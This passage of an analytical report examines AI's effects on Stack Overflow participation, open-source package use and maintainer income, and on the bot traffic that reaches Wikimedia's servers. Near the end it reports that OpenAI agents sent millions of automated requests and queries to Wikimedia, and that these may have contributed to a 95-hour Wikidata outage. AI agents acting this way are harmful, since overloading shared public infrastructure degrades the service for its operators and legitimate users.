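| More than 100 | 16,000 | −15% |

The pattern across programming languages supports the idea that people were switching to ChatGPT. Tags differ between sites, so here the researchers could only look for a break in each language's own trend on Stack Overflow. Among 69 languages and related tools, those with more GitHub projects, and so more public code for training a model, tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest declines. Posts about CUDA, which programmers use to run AI workloads on Nvidia's graphics cards, rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Developers' pay in a language was not clearly related to the change in posts.

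The researchers chose to end the comparison at May 2023. Good models later became available in Russia and China, and models improved at mathematics, so the four comparison sites were no longer largely unaffected by AI. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow kept falling, to about 30,000 by May 2024, but by then there was no similar, unaffected site to compare it with. The 25 percent estimate therefore covers only the first, smaller part of the decline.

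### Estimates from other studies

Several groups have used other methods. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) covers Stack Overflow and developer communities on Reddit from October 2021 to March 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise its estimate for Stack Overflow as a fall of roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks. It found no decline on Reddit. Xue and co-authors, who made their comparisons within Stack Overflow, reported a fall of only 2.6 percent in their 2023 version and an average fall of 14 percent, rising to 27.9 percent, in their 2026 version.

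Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), who collected these figures in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, suspect that many such estimates measure something other than ChatGPT's effect. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on topics such as law, money or computer trouble with 90 hobby communities over the same months. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

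The researchers then reran the whole analysis for each of 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had launched on that date. These reruns often produced "effects" as large as those in the published studies, because different kinds of communities were already growing at different rates. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 percent after the real launch, but they had been falling at about that rate before it.

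This is a good reason to distrust any simple before-and-after figure. It is less of a problem for del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who used comparison sites over the same months and checked whether the sites had been drifting apart. Their design still has only one affected site, so if Stack Overflow had made an unpopular change in December 2022, the method would have attributed the effect to ChatGPT. Drift of 18 percent a year is also too slow to produce a fall of 99 percent in four years. Ibrahim and Zaki's findings are most useful for showing the limits of generalising from Stack Overflow. Unlike programmers, people with a question about a lease or a tax form kept asking strangers, at least at first.

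### Which questions went missing

In a working paper summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Simin Li and Neha Sharma studied what people asked in about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They classed a question as novel if the tags its asker chose had never appeared together before, on the theory that the asker was combining tools in an undocumented way.

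After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, or about 10,700 a month. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the launch, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Li and Sharma call this selective substitution, because people took routine problems to AI but kept posting unfamiliar ones on Stack Overflow. A new pair of tags is only a rough sign of novelty, since somebody may use a new library with an old language and still have an ordinary problem.

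Other researchers measured difficulty directly and reached similar conclusions. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), by Helic and Santos, compared questions from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, with the same period a year earlier as a control. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that Helic and Santos found the remaining questions harder and longer, and that a study by Gallea found them more complex and better documented. These findings are compatible with the flat vote scores, because readers can like an easy question as much as a hard one.

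*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series. The researchers used a language model to grade 54,600 sampled Python questions by difficulty, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human graders agreed. Between late 2020 and late 2025, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7 percent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. This shift was concentrated in popular topics, where a model has the most examples to learn from. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions was about 80 percent below its earlier trend three years after ChatGPT's release, and it tended to fall faster for languages that had previously drawn more questions. Han and colleagues had no unaffected site for comparison, so their estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

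The share of advanced or novel questions can rise even as their number falls. Between November 2022 and December 2025, the site's monthly questions fell by about 96 percent. Before ChatGPT, 15 of every 100 Python questions were advanced. If Python questions fell at the same rate as the site's, then three years later people were asking only about two advanced questions for every 15 they had asked before. The number of novel questions must have fallen too. Li and Sharma's figures imply that programmers asked about 43,000 of them a month around the time of ChatGPT's launch, and in September 2026 the whole site received 969 questions of any kind. Selective substitution describes 2023 well, but by 2026 programmers had also stopped asking most of the hard questions on the site.

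Stack Overflow is more optimistic. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which the company's head of community cites its 2026 developer survey. In the survey, 64 percent said they visit less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced ones and visiting to check AI-generated answers. Individual users may well be doing this, but the monthly counts show that too few are doing it to replace the hard questions the site has lost.

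### The people who answer, and the people who might have

The number of answers fell faster than the number of questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers in a period before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 in one after it, a fall of 22 percent. Questions with an accepted answer, one the asker has marked as solving the problem, fell by 26 percent. These before-and-after figures include whatever decline was already under way. The number of answers per question had been falling for some time, and jpluimers found that it was above one until about 2018 and below one from 2020.

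Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that experienced users and experts cut back more on answering than on asking. They suggest that answering earns less recognition when fewer people visit, much like the mechanism in the Koren model of open source. More recently, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

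The evidence on newcomers appears contradictory. In the early comparison, first posts fell by only 8 percent, whereas Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop among new users. A study by Du and co-authors, described in SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), may help explain the difference. It covers seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. After ChatGPT's launch, newcomers to the sites whose questions AI handles well became about half as likely to be taking part a year later, while participation by committed regulars hardly changed.

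First posts on Stack Overflow held up fairly well in those early months, but posts by people with one to ten earlier posts fell by 22 percent. This fits a pattern in which people still came with a question but didn't return with another.

Whether the regulars are also leaving is less clear. In Ching's study, high-reputation users withdrew, but committed users in the communities Du studied mostly stayed. The two studies cover different sites and define a committed user differently. When experts leave, questions go unanswered right away, while the loss of newcomers does its damage years later, when nobody has taken the experts' place.

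### Moderation, saturation and other places to ask

Stack Overflow had problems long before ChatGPT. Its moderators close questions that repeat earlier ones or that they consider badly written, and many beginners found this hostile. In a sample of 968 posts by new users cited by PPC Land, 49 percent were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), the engineer Behnam Bastani blames "years of gatekeeping and moderator friction" for weakening the site before AI completed its decline.

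A second explanation is saturation. Someone who wants to undo a change in Git can read the existing answer, so a site that works well should need fewer new questions over time. jpluimers makes this point and adds that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade.

People also found other places to ask. Some moved to groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer interviewed by ITPro, now ends up on GitHub Issues, the pages where a project's developers discuss bugs.

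All of these probably contributed to the decline up to 2022, but they may not explain why it was so much faster afterwards. Monthly questions fell by about 7 percent a year between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Had that continued, the site would have received around 82,000 questions in September 2026. The fall was steeper between 2020 and 2022, about 15 percent a year, partly because the pandemic had pushed up the 2020 total. Even at that pace, the site would have received about 58,000 questions that month, rather than the actual 969.

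The timing also points to AI. People had complained about strict moderation long before late 2022, and there is no reason saturation would speed up in a particular December. Han and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift away from popular topics, even though common questions were presumably filling up the site then too. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of developers who said they used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

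Still, AI did not cause the whole gap between 58,000 and 969. The causes reinforce each other. People who expect a moderator to close their question have more reason to try a chatbot, and when a forum has fewer experts, answers come more slowly, which drives away people who would have preferred a human. ChatGPT may have started a decline that the site's own weaknesses then accelerated. Schmalbach, who visited ten times a day before AI, thinks people would have put up with the moderation if nothing better had come along.

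### From public answers to private ones

The size of the loss depends on what would have happened to the questions people no longer post. Many would have asked for something the site had already explained. A programmer who gets that explanation from a chatbot saves time, no volunteer has to write it again, and the old answer stays online. On this view, the fall in questions mostly saves people effort, and Stack Overflow's head of community is right that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge.

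That argument explains much of the early decline, when routine questions went first, but not all of it. True duplicates made up only about 3 percent of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. The posts that vanished were no worse, by readers' votes, than those that remained. An easy question may also have no existing answer, for instance because the software came out last week.

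A public answer can keep improving after the first person has used it. Two years later, somebody may add a comment that the method no longer works in version 3, and the next visitor sees it. KIberblick contrasts this with an answer from an AI agent, which stays in one person's chat history. Five colleagues may put the same question to their agents and get five slightly different answers, with no dates and no record of which one failed. The person who asked can test the code, but nobody else benefits from the test.

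How much the move to other forums matters depends on where people went. Discussions on GitHub Issues are usually public, and search engines can find them. Other members of a Discord or Telegram group can learn from its discussions, but these are mostly closed to outsiders, as chatbot conversations are.

Stack Overflow's archive is intact, but the asking and answering that produced it is close to stopping. The roughly 24 million questions are still useful, and those on settled subjects such as Git will stay useful for a long time. PPC Land notes that the newest entries increasingly describe an older generation of tools. The decline mainly hurts people who work with recent software, and beginners who used to learn by reading other people's questions and then answering a few themselves.

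### Does AI run out of answers to learn from?

Early language models learned a lot about programming from Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues note that Stack Exchange data was a core component of both Meta's first LLaMA model and The Pile, an open collection of training text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore warned in 2024 that chatbots might cut off their own supply of training data. They doubted that AI-written text could replace it, because experiments had shown that models deteriorate when trained on earlier models' output, an effect called model collapse.

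So far, coding models in general have kept improving enormously even as new questions on Stack Overflow dried up. One reason is that programs, unlike most text, can be checked automatically. An AI developer can have a model write a program, run it against tests and reward the model when it passes, without needing a human answer. Such tests also weaken the case for expecting model collapse, because the experiments that produced collapse trained models on unchecked model output, whereas tests remove much of the faulty code.

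AI companies can also train on public code and documentation, and on users' conversations where their terms allow it. Some license Stack Overflow's archive; ITPro names Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Agents can also look up what a model hasn't memorised as they work. PPC Land reports that Google has opened an interface that lets AI assistants search about 40 million documents, with updates every 24 hours. Schmalbach pastes official documentation into an AI system instead of reading it.

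Documentation describes how software should behave, and a test checks only what somebody thought to test. Stack Overflow was good at covering the problems that both miss, such as a printer driver that fails on one model of laptop, or a database setting that looks fine for months and then loses data under heavy load. An agent can discover some of these problems by experiment, but not those that appear only on unusual hardware or after six months of use. According to KIberblick, it is an open question whether code and documentation can make up for the missing discussions of new frameworks. One way to find out would be to compare how well models handle equally well-documented libraries released before and after the questions stopped.

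The stronger worry is that a few firms now own knowledge that anyone could once use, which holds even if no leading model ever runs short of data. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its fix didn't work and explains why, the exchange contains much of what a Stack Overflow thread used to. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this exchange belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. A large AI company can learn from its users' corrections, but a university group or small competitor that once downloaded the same kind of knowledge for free can't.

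Stack Overflow is trying to make some of these solutions public again. Its new service, Stack Overflow for Agents, is in beta and lets AI agents share solutions and check one another's. If companies allow their agents to post there, people with obscure errors might again find that a person or an agent has already solved them.

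## Open source packages: use and contact with maintainers

Stack Overflow lost both readers and contributors when programmers took their questions to chatbots. A software package can stay in use while its maintainers lose contact with users, because an AI agent that saves somebody a visit to the package's website still downloads the package. In the Koren model, this gap between use and contact eventually reduces the number of packages that developers share. Records from registries and GitHub give some support for the gap, since downloads have grown faster than contact with maintainers. They also show a surge in new packages, which the model did not predict.

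### What a download counts

Downloads of popular packages are growing fast. *Data deep dive #1*, by the data science company probabl, reports more than 2 billion downloads of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, in one year, 93 percent more than the year before. Malo and colleagues found that downloads from PyPI and npm grew faster after February 2025, when the first widely used coding agents appeared. On npm, this acceleration more than offset a slowdown that had begun around ChatGPT's release.

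Automated systems also download packages. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that PyPI's logs record the package, its version, the time and the program that installed it. Researchers can filter out mirrors, which copy the registry to other servers. Automated build systems are harder to filter out because they use the same installer as people do, and they reinstall a project's packages whenever somebody changes its code. A coding agent that starts each task in a fresh workspace may also install the same 50 packages ten times in a day for one developer. Rising downloads therefore overstate the growth in users by an unknown amount.

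A gap between downloads and attention can also be harmless. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, reports 103.8 million downloads a month for Anthropic's toolkit but only 3,300 stars on GitHub. MetaGPT, a favourite of researchers, has 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads. Programmers star projects that interest them, but install infrastructure without much thought. Finding out what AI has changed therefore requires comparing downloads and attention over time.

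### Copilot in Python but not in R

The best comparison so far covers code completion rather than agents. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2021, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. It supported Python from the start but not R, a language that statisticians use. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) treats this difference as a natural experiment. Both languages are mainly for working with data and have large communities on GitHub, so changes in R can indicate what would have happened to Python without Copilot.

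*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) applied the idea to 36 months of data on 1,351 packages that exist in both languages. The dividing date is October 2021, when Copilot became available in more code editors and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. The estimates measure the effect of access to Copilot, whether or not a developer used it. Some R programmers also had access, which would make the estimates too small.

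Batikas looked at three levels of commitment. Forking a project, or making one's own copy of it on GitHub, takes a click and is often the first step towards a pull request. Installing a package takes slightly more effort. Declaring it as a dependency, in the file where a project lists the packages it needs, is a choice people tend to keep for years. The table shows changes relative to R, first for all packages and then grouped by how many other projects already depended on them. A dash means no statistically significant change.

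| Packages | Forks | Downloads | New dependent projects per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6% | +10.3% | – |
| Least depended-on quarter | – | – | – |
| Second quarter | – | +8.7% | – |
| Third quarter | +2.8% | +29.0% | – |
| Most depended-on quarter | +5.4% | +8.8% | +0.22 |

Forks per download fell by about 7 percent because downloads rose more than forks did. This is not evidence that contact with maintainers fell, since a maintainer with more forks than before has lost little. Fork counts are also a poor measure of visits to the documentation or the sponsors' page, where the money usually comes from.

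### Fewer packages in effect

The clearer result concerns which packages other software depends on. Batikas measured how concentrated these dependencies are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared market shares. If four packages each have a quarter of all dependencies, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, it is 0.52. Economists usually multiply the result by 10,000.

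A second measure, entropy, is highest when all shares are equal:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is each package's share. The quantity e^*H* is the number of equally popular packages that would give the same variety. For the four equal packages it is 4, and for the lopsided four it is about 2.6.

After Copilot's arrival, the HHI of Python's dependencies rose by 1.90 points relative to R's, and entropy fell by 0.030. Since e^(−0.030) is about 0.97, the fall in entropy is equivalent to going from 961 equally used packages to about 933, which is the loss of "28 effective packages" in Batikas's summary. This can happen without any package disappearing, if dependencies become more concentrated on the most popular packages. Stars, forks and contributors did not become more concentrated.

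A loss of 3 percent is small, and Batikas ran two checks on whether it was real. The first was a placebo test with a false launch date, October 2020, like the reruns Ibrahim and Zaki did for ChatGPT, and it showed no effect on any of four measures of concentration. The second repeated the comparison with Rust in place of Python and Haskell in place of R. The HHI rose by 3.39 points and entropy fell by 0.055, a loss of about 5 percent of effective packages.

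The second check, which compares Rust and Haskell, matters more because Python is the main language of AI research. Even without Copilot, the AI boom could have drawn developers to a few famous machine-learning packages in Python, with little effect on R. This problem is much smaller for Rust and Haskell. Still, two pairs of languages is a small sample, and Rust was growing quickly for other reasons.

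### Which packages the models suggest

Batikas also tested a likely cause, Copilot's suggestions. Given the beginnings of real import statements (the lines that load a package), models like the one behind Copilot suggested packages from the most depended-on quarter 2.33 times as often. The models showed the same preference among R packages, but the gains in dependents appeared only in Python, where programmers could get the suggestions. The models' completions predicted a package's gains, but how often the package occurred in training data did not.

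Newer chat models also tend to recommend popular, established libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the libraries that several models recommended for programming problems from Stack Overflow. The median recommended library had 6,962 stars and 1,140 dependent projects, and for the typical model, the median library was more than seven years old.

This may be good for users, since most of the bugs in old and popular packages have been found. André Staltz, who works at the security company Socket, considers the packages that AI picks "by and large better than what humans would choose". The developer of a better but newer library is at a disadvantage, because it rarely appears in the models' answers.

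Batikas expects agents to concentrate dependencies further. With autocomplete, a person still decides what goes into the dependency file, but an agent can write the file itself. The prediction sounds plausible, though the experiment can't test it. Agents can also search a registry, read current documentation and try several candidate packages, which the Copilot of 2021 could not do.

### Activity inside existing projects

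Users also meet maintainers by contributing code, and studies disagree about how Copilot affects these contributions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2026) combined GitHub's records of Copilot use with public project data and found that code contributions to a project rose by 5.9 percent. People in those projects also spent more effort coordinating. *The impact of generative AI on open-source projects* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis, found more new projects but no increase in output within existing ones. If anything, output in existing projects declined, especially in repositories belonging to organisations.

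Maintainers may also be somewhat harder to reach, regardless of how many people contact them. Scientific American describes a Harvard Business School working paper in which open source developers with AI assistance shifted time from reviewing contributions and managing open issues to writing code.

None of these studies measured the visits that bring in sponsors and customers, which are the main focus of the Koren model. The best-known evidence on those visits comes from one company.

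### Tailwind

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, made most of its money selling ready-made page designs and components. On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*.

Adam Wathan, the founder of Tailwind, turned down a change proposed on GitHub that would have served the framework's documentation in a form convenient for language models. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he explained that traffic to the documentation was down about 40 percent from early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80 percent, even though the framework was growing faster than ever. He said the documentation was the only way people found out about the paid products. Making Tailwind easier for AI systems to use would have helped its users, but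 it would also have given them less reason to visit the documentation.

*Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* (The Decoder) reports that layoffs at Tailwind left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee to maintain one of the world's most popular frameworks of its kind.

Revenue fell by much more than traffic. If both figures start from the same date, each visit brought in only a third of what it used to. The people most likely to buy may have been the first to stop visiting. A simpler explanation is that AI also replaced the product, since a coding agent can produce a decent pricing page or sign-up form in a minute, which is roughly what Tailwind had been selling. In that case, a company selling the same designs without a free framework would also have lost customers, and only part of Tailwind's loss would be due to the missing visits. Wathan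 blames AI for the whole decline and doesn't separate the effect of fewer visits from the effect of AI replacing the product.

Tailwind's case shows that a package's use and its maker's income can move in opposite directions, but a single firm can't show how often this happens. The figures are Wathan's own, and Tailwind depended unusually heavily on visits to its documentation. The example is also subject to selection bias, because a firm in the same position that did well would not have made the news.

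Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, reports that Google searches for date pickers, the small calendars on booking forms, fell by about 80 percent between 2024 and 2026 among people using the React library. Meanwhile, downloads of react-datepicker, a popular date picker package, grew faster and faster. Programmers now use Google less for everything, and agents probably inflate the download figure, so the actual gap between searches and use is narrower than these trends imply. But a developer who never searches for a date picker is unlikely to visit its maintainers' page.

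### The surge in new packages

Publishing on PyPI has grown, even though one might expect fewer people to publish if maintainers are losing contact with users. On 12 March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) still found no visible effect of AI on PyPI. Developers had been adding between 5,000 and 15,000 packages in a typical month, and the few spikes came from spam and malware. An update in April reported more than 25,000 new packages in March, nearly double the number a year earlier.

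Malo and colleagues give the longest academic series. They compared growth in three periods: before ChatGPT, from ChatGPT's release to January 2025, and after coding agents arrived in February 2025. Growth slowed in the second period and rose again in the third. New packages on PyPI grew by an average of 26 percent a year in the first period, 1 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the figures were 39, 19 and 123 percent.

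To remove throwaway packages, the researchers then counted only PyPI projects with a second release within 90 days and Rust packages with more than one version, and the acceleration remained. After one year of the new trend, the monthly count was about 1.2 times what the trend of the chatbot years would have produced on PyPI, and about 3.3 times on crates.io. Growth also sped up on the Ruby and PHP registries.

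Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused this, and the dates would not support a strong claim. When they tested each month as the turning point, the best fit was August 2024 for PyPI, half a year before the agents arrived, and August 2025 for crates.io. Changes in registry policy and remaining spam could also have contributed.

For npm, the largest registry, their series covers only downloads. The counts of new packages come from Staltz, whose employer, Socket, sells automatic package scanning and benefits if customers think there are too many packages to check by hand. But Socket copies every package, so it is well placed to count them. Staltz found about 40,000 new npm packages a month in the second half of 2025 and about 100,000 a month by May 2026. The number of new packages with at least 100 downloads a week rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000. That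 threshold is low, because mirrors and security scanners, including Socket's, download new packages automatically.

To estimate how many packages were written with AI, Staltz searched their introductory pages for em dashes, which AI systems used heavily at the time. The share of packages with an em dash rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. That would be roughly 2,000 packages a month before the surge and 30,000 during it, a difference equal to a little under half of the total monthly increase. The rest of the increase either came from AI-written packages without em dashes or had other causes.

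There is better evidence of AI authorship for MCP servers, a new kind of small package that connects AI agents to outside tools such as calendars and databases. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) searched the first month of each server's change history for signs of an AI assistant. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Agents are therefore helping to write much of the software that other agents use.

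Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closest to measuring how much the tools themselves contribute. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and knew which AI tools each one used. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But the same developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do themselves, for which extra AI output is a poor substitute.

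An increase of that size per developer can't fully explain a registry growing two and a half times as fast. Newcomers may account for much of the rest. Malo and colleagues report that GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. Many of the new accounts may be inactive, but some must belong to people who could not have published a package before.

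### A wrong prediction or an early one

The surge contradicts one part of the Koren model. In the model's short-run stage, the number of projects rises but the number of published packages does not, whereas in reality the number of packages rose sharply. The most likely reason is that agents have reduced the effort needed to publish, which the model holds fixed.

This doesn't rule out the long-run prediction. In the model, the number of packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of publishing. If that cost fell by 60 percent and nothing else changed, there would be two and a half times as many packages, about the rise that Socket saw on npm. If maintainers then lost 70 percent of their reward, the number would drop to three quarters of its original level. The theory is compatible with a boom followed by a decline, but also with a boom that lasts because the cost of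 publishing keeps falling. A few months of registry data aren't enough to distinguish the two.

The counts also don't quite match the model, because registries report new packages and the model is about the packages available at any time. A hundred thousand new packages a month add little to the commons if their developers soon abandon them or nobody installs them. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise.

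### Who maintains the new packages

Most of the packages from the 2026 surge are less than a year old, so it is too early to know how many their authors will abandon. A second release within 90 days, the test Malo and colleagues used, shows only that someone was still working on the package soon after its first release.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed code for longer, though in existing repositories where people were already reviewing changes. It compared 508 agent-written files with 508 human-written files from the same 100 repositories. Over at least six months, the agents' files received 1,543 changes and the human-written files 1,695, or about three per file in both cases. This is reassuring if it means the agents' code needed no more fixing, but less so if people were avoiding code that nobody on the project had written.

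New projects tend to have few contributors and can easily lose them. Malo and colleagues studied open source projects that describe themselves as alternatives to a commercial product. The newer ones had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those started before ChatGPT. These figures exaggerate the difference, because older projects have had years to recruit and the sample was small.

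AI-built software can attract attention. The Craft suite is a set of 12 free applications intended as alternatives to products such as Photoshop and Excel. Its developers made 11,760 commits in 12 days, at least 61 percent of them with an AI tool credited as co-author, and 2,075 outsiders filed issues. According to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical application is half ready for real work. The developers had plenty of contact with users, and many reports to handle for software barely two weeks old.

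Agents may also reduce the work of maintaining a package, an effect that neither the package counts nor the Koren model reflects. An author who published a small library with an agent's help can have the agent fix it when a new version of Python breaks it. Such a library could survive with very little encouragement from its users. But somebody still has to notice that it is broken, start the agent and publish the new version, and an author who has not heard from a user in two years may not be checking whether the library still works.

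## Machine traffic on Wikipedia and other free services

Agents install packages and read pages from servers that have limited capacity and cost money to run. The Wikimedia Foundation has published some of the most detailed figures on the load that automated traffic puts on its servers. The 2025 figures cover crawlers and other bots of all kinds, while a report from October 2026 covers AI agents specifically.

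### Why rare pages cost more than popular ones

*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation by Petrillo and Müller to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a network of two primary data centres and five caching centres. Together they handle about 25 billion page views a month. When somebody requests an article that nobody nearby has read lately, the request goes to a primary data centre. The caching centre then keeps a copy of the article and serves it to the next readers.

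Suppose 1,000 people in one region read the article on photosynthesis in an afternoon. One request reaches the primary data centre, and a regional cache serves the other 999. A crawler that fetches 1,000 obscure articles may send all 1,000 requests to the primary data centre, causing up to 1,000 times as much work there for the same number of page views. A bigger cache would not help much, because the crawler is unlikely to request the same article again until its next pass through the site.

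People also make requests that take a lot of computing to serve. When the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, readers rushed to an article that editors were changing minute by minute, and each edit made the cached copies out of date.

Bandwidth is a separate cost that caching doesn't remove, because even a cached video has to be sent to every viewer. Wikimedia ran short of bandwidth in December 2024, when Jimmy Carter died. The servers handled the more than 2.8 million views his English Wikipedia article drew in a day. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the normal network traffic. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and some pages loaded slowly.

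### Wikimedia's figures for 2024 and 2025

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) write in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the network should have coped with the surge in the Carter episode, but bots had already taken up much of the spare capacity. Between January 2024 and the spring of 2025, Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent. They attribute most of the growth to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. If bots caused all of the growth, the traffic they added made up a third of media traffic by 2025 (50 units out of every 150).

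The 50 percent growth applies only to media files. The later IETF presentation describes it as growth in "bandwidth usage" without that restriction, so anyone who quotes that wording will overstate the growth in total traffic.

The best-known figure is that bots sent at least 65 percent of the expensive traffic reaching Wikimedia's primary data centres, although they accounted for only about 35 percent of page views. Wikimedia's engineers discovered this by chance. While moving some systems, they noticed that only a fraction of this traffic came from software that ran JavaScript, the code that browsers execute on web pages, and they looked more closely.

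Those two percentages show how much more expensive a typical bot is. Take 1,000 page views, 350 by bots and 650 by people, and assume that they cause 100 expensive requests. Bots cause 65 of these, or 18.6 for every 100 pages they view. People cause 35, or 5.4 for every 100 pages. The ratio is

(0.65 / 0.35) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

and it stays the same whatever number of expensive requests one assumes. Per page viewed, bots therefore caused about 3.4 times as many expensive requests as people did. This is a rough figure, because one percentage counts requests and the other counts page views, and a single view can trigger several requests. Petrillo and Müller repeat both percentages, but that isn't independent confirmation, since Birgit Müller (spelled Mueller in the earlier post) worked on both.

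Search engines and researchers also crawl Wikipedia, so neither percentage measures AI traffic alone. Mueller and colleagues say that most of the growth in requests comes from bots collecting training data "and other use cases", but they don't split the 65 percent between the two. They also give no earlier value, so the figure doesn't show whether the bots' share of expensive traffic has grown. Crawlers have always read unpopular pages, and that share may already have been large in 2020. The growth in media bandwidth is better evidence that traffic changed during the AI boom.

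Volunteers also objected that Wikimedia had left crawlers no better option. Anyone who wants Wikipedia's text can download it in one large file, called a dump, which puts far less strain on the servers than millions of separate requests. But a contributor called HaeB, commenting under the republished post, pointed out that for over a decade there had been no public dump of the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, the media library. Even a company willing to behave well had to fetch the images one by one, and Wikimedia asked such users to stay below 25 megabits per second. If the average file is 4 megabytes, copying the whole collection at that speed would take nearly six years.

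Mueller accepted that dumps might help researchers and volunteer developers but doubted that they would satisfy companies. She replied that scrapers prefer a tool that works on every website, and Wikimedia also saw them fetching content already available in dumps or through its paid service. The missing dump may therefore explain part of the demand for images, but it can't explain why bots also crawl the text.

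Petrillo and Müller offer one reason why bots keep returning to a collection that changes slowly. Several teams in a large company may each collect the same data, and the company doesn't always know that they do.

### The load in 2026

In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) reported that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load" and announced limits on how fast programs may request data. In the overview of its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation blames "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but gives no new percentage to compare with the previous year's 65%.

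The plan does give some idea of how much work scrapers create. According to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), one target is for the engineers who keep the sites running to spend 50 percent less time fighting scrapers. Another is to keep enough capacity in reserve to show popular media to people without major incidents, because that reserve fell short when Carter died.

In May 2026, scrapers overloaded the Wikidata Query Service and caused a partial outage. Wikidata is a free database of facts, and the service lets anyone search it for, say, every bridge in Japan built before 1900. The database has to find and combine matching facts, which can take far more work than sending a finished article. Caching results helps little when each program sends a different query.

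Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) draws on Wikimedia's incident report to describe an outage that lasted almost 95 hours, from 7 to 11 May. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out. The overloaded database also rejected updates from Wikimedia's own software, so six servers kept serving data more than 20 hours old.

Engineers first looked for the source in a sample of one in every 128 requests, but the sample missed the scraper responsible. They found it on the fourth day by reading the logs directly. A sample can miss a scraper that sends only a few queries, even if each one puts a heavy load on the servers. For example, a program that sends a very slow query every 30 seconds makes 2,880 requests a day, and only about 22 of them would appear in such a sample. Meanwhile, the limits that the engineers had set using the sample were blocking legitimate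 users, and the engineers later removed those limits.

In October, Wikimedia announced that OpenAI agents had been active on its sites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to the May outage. The incident report attributes the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI. Novaknown notes that Wikimedia has not said whether the scraper missing from the sample was one of OpenAI's agents.

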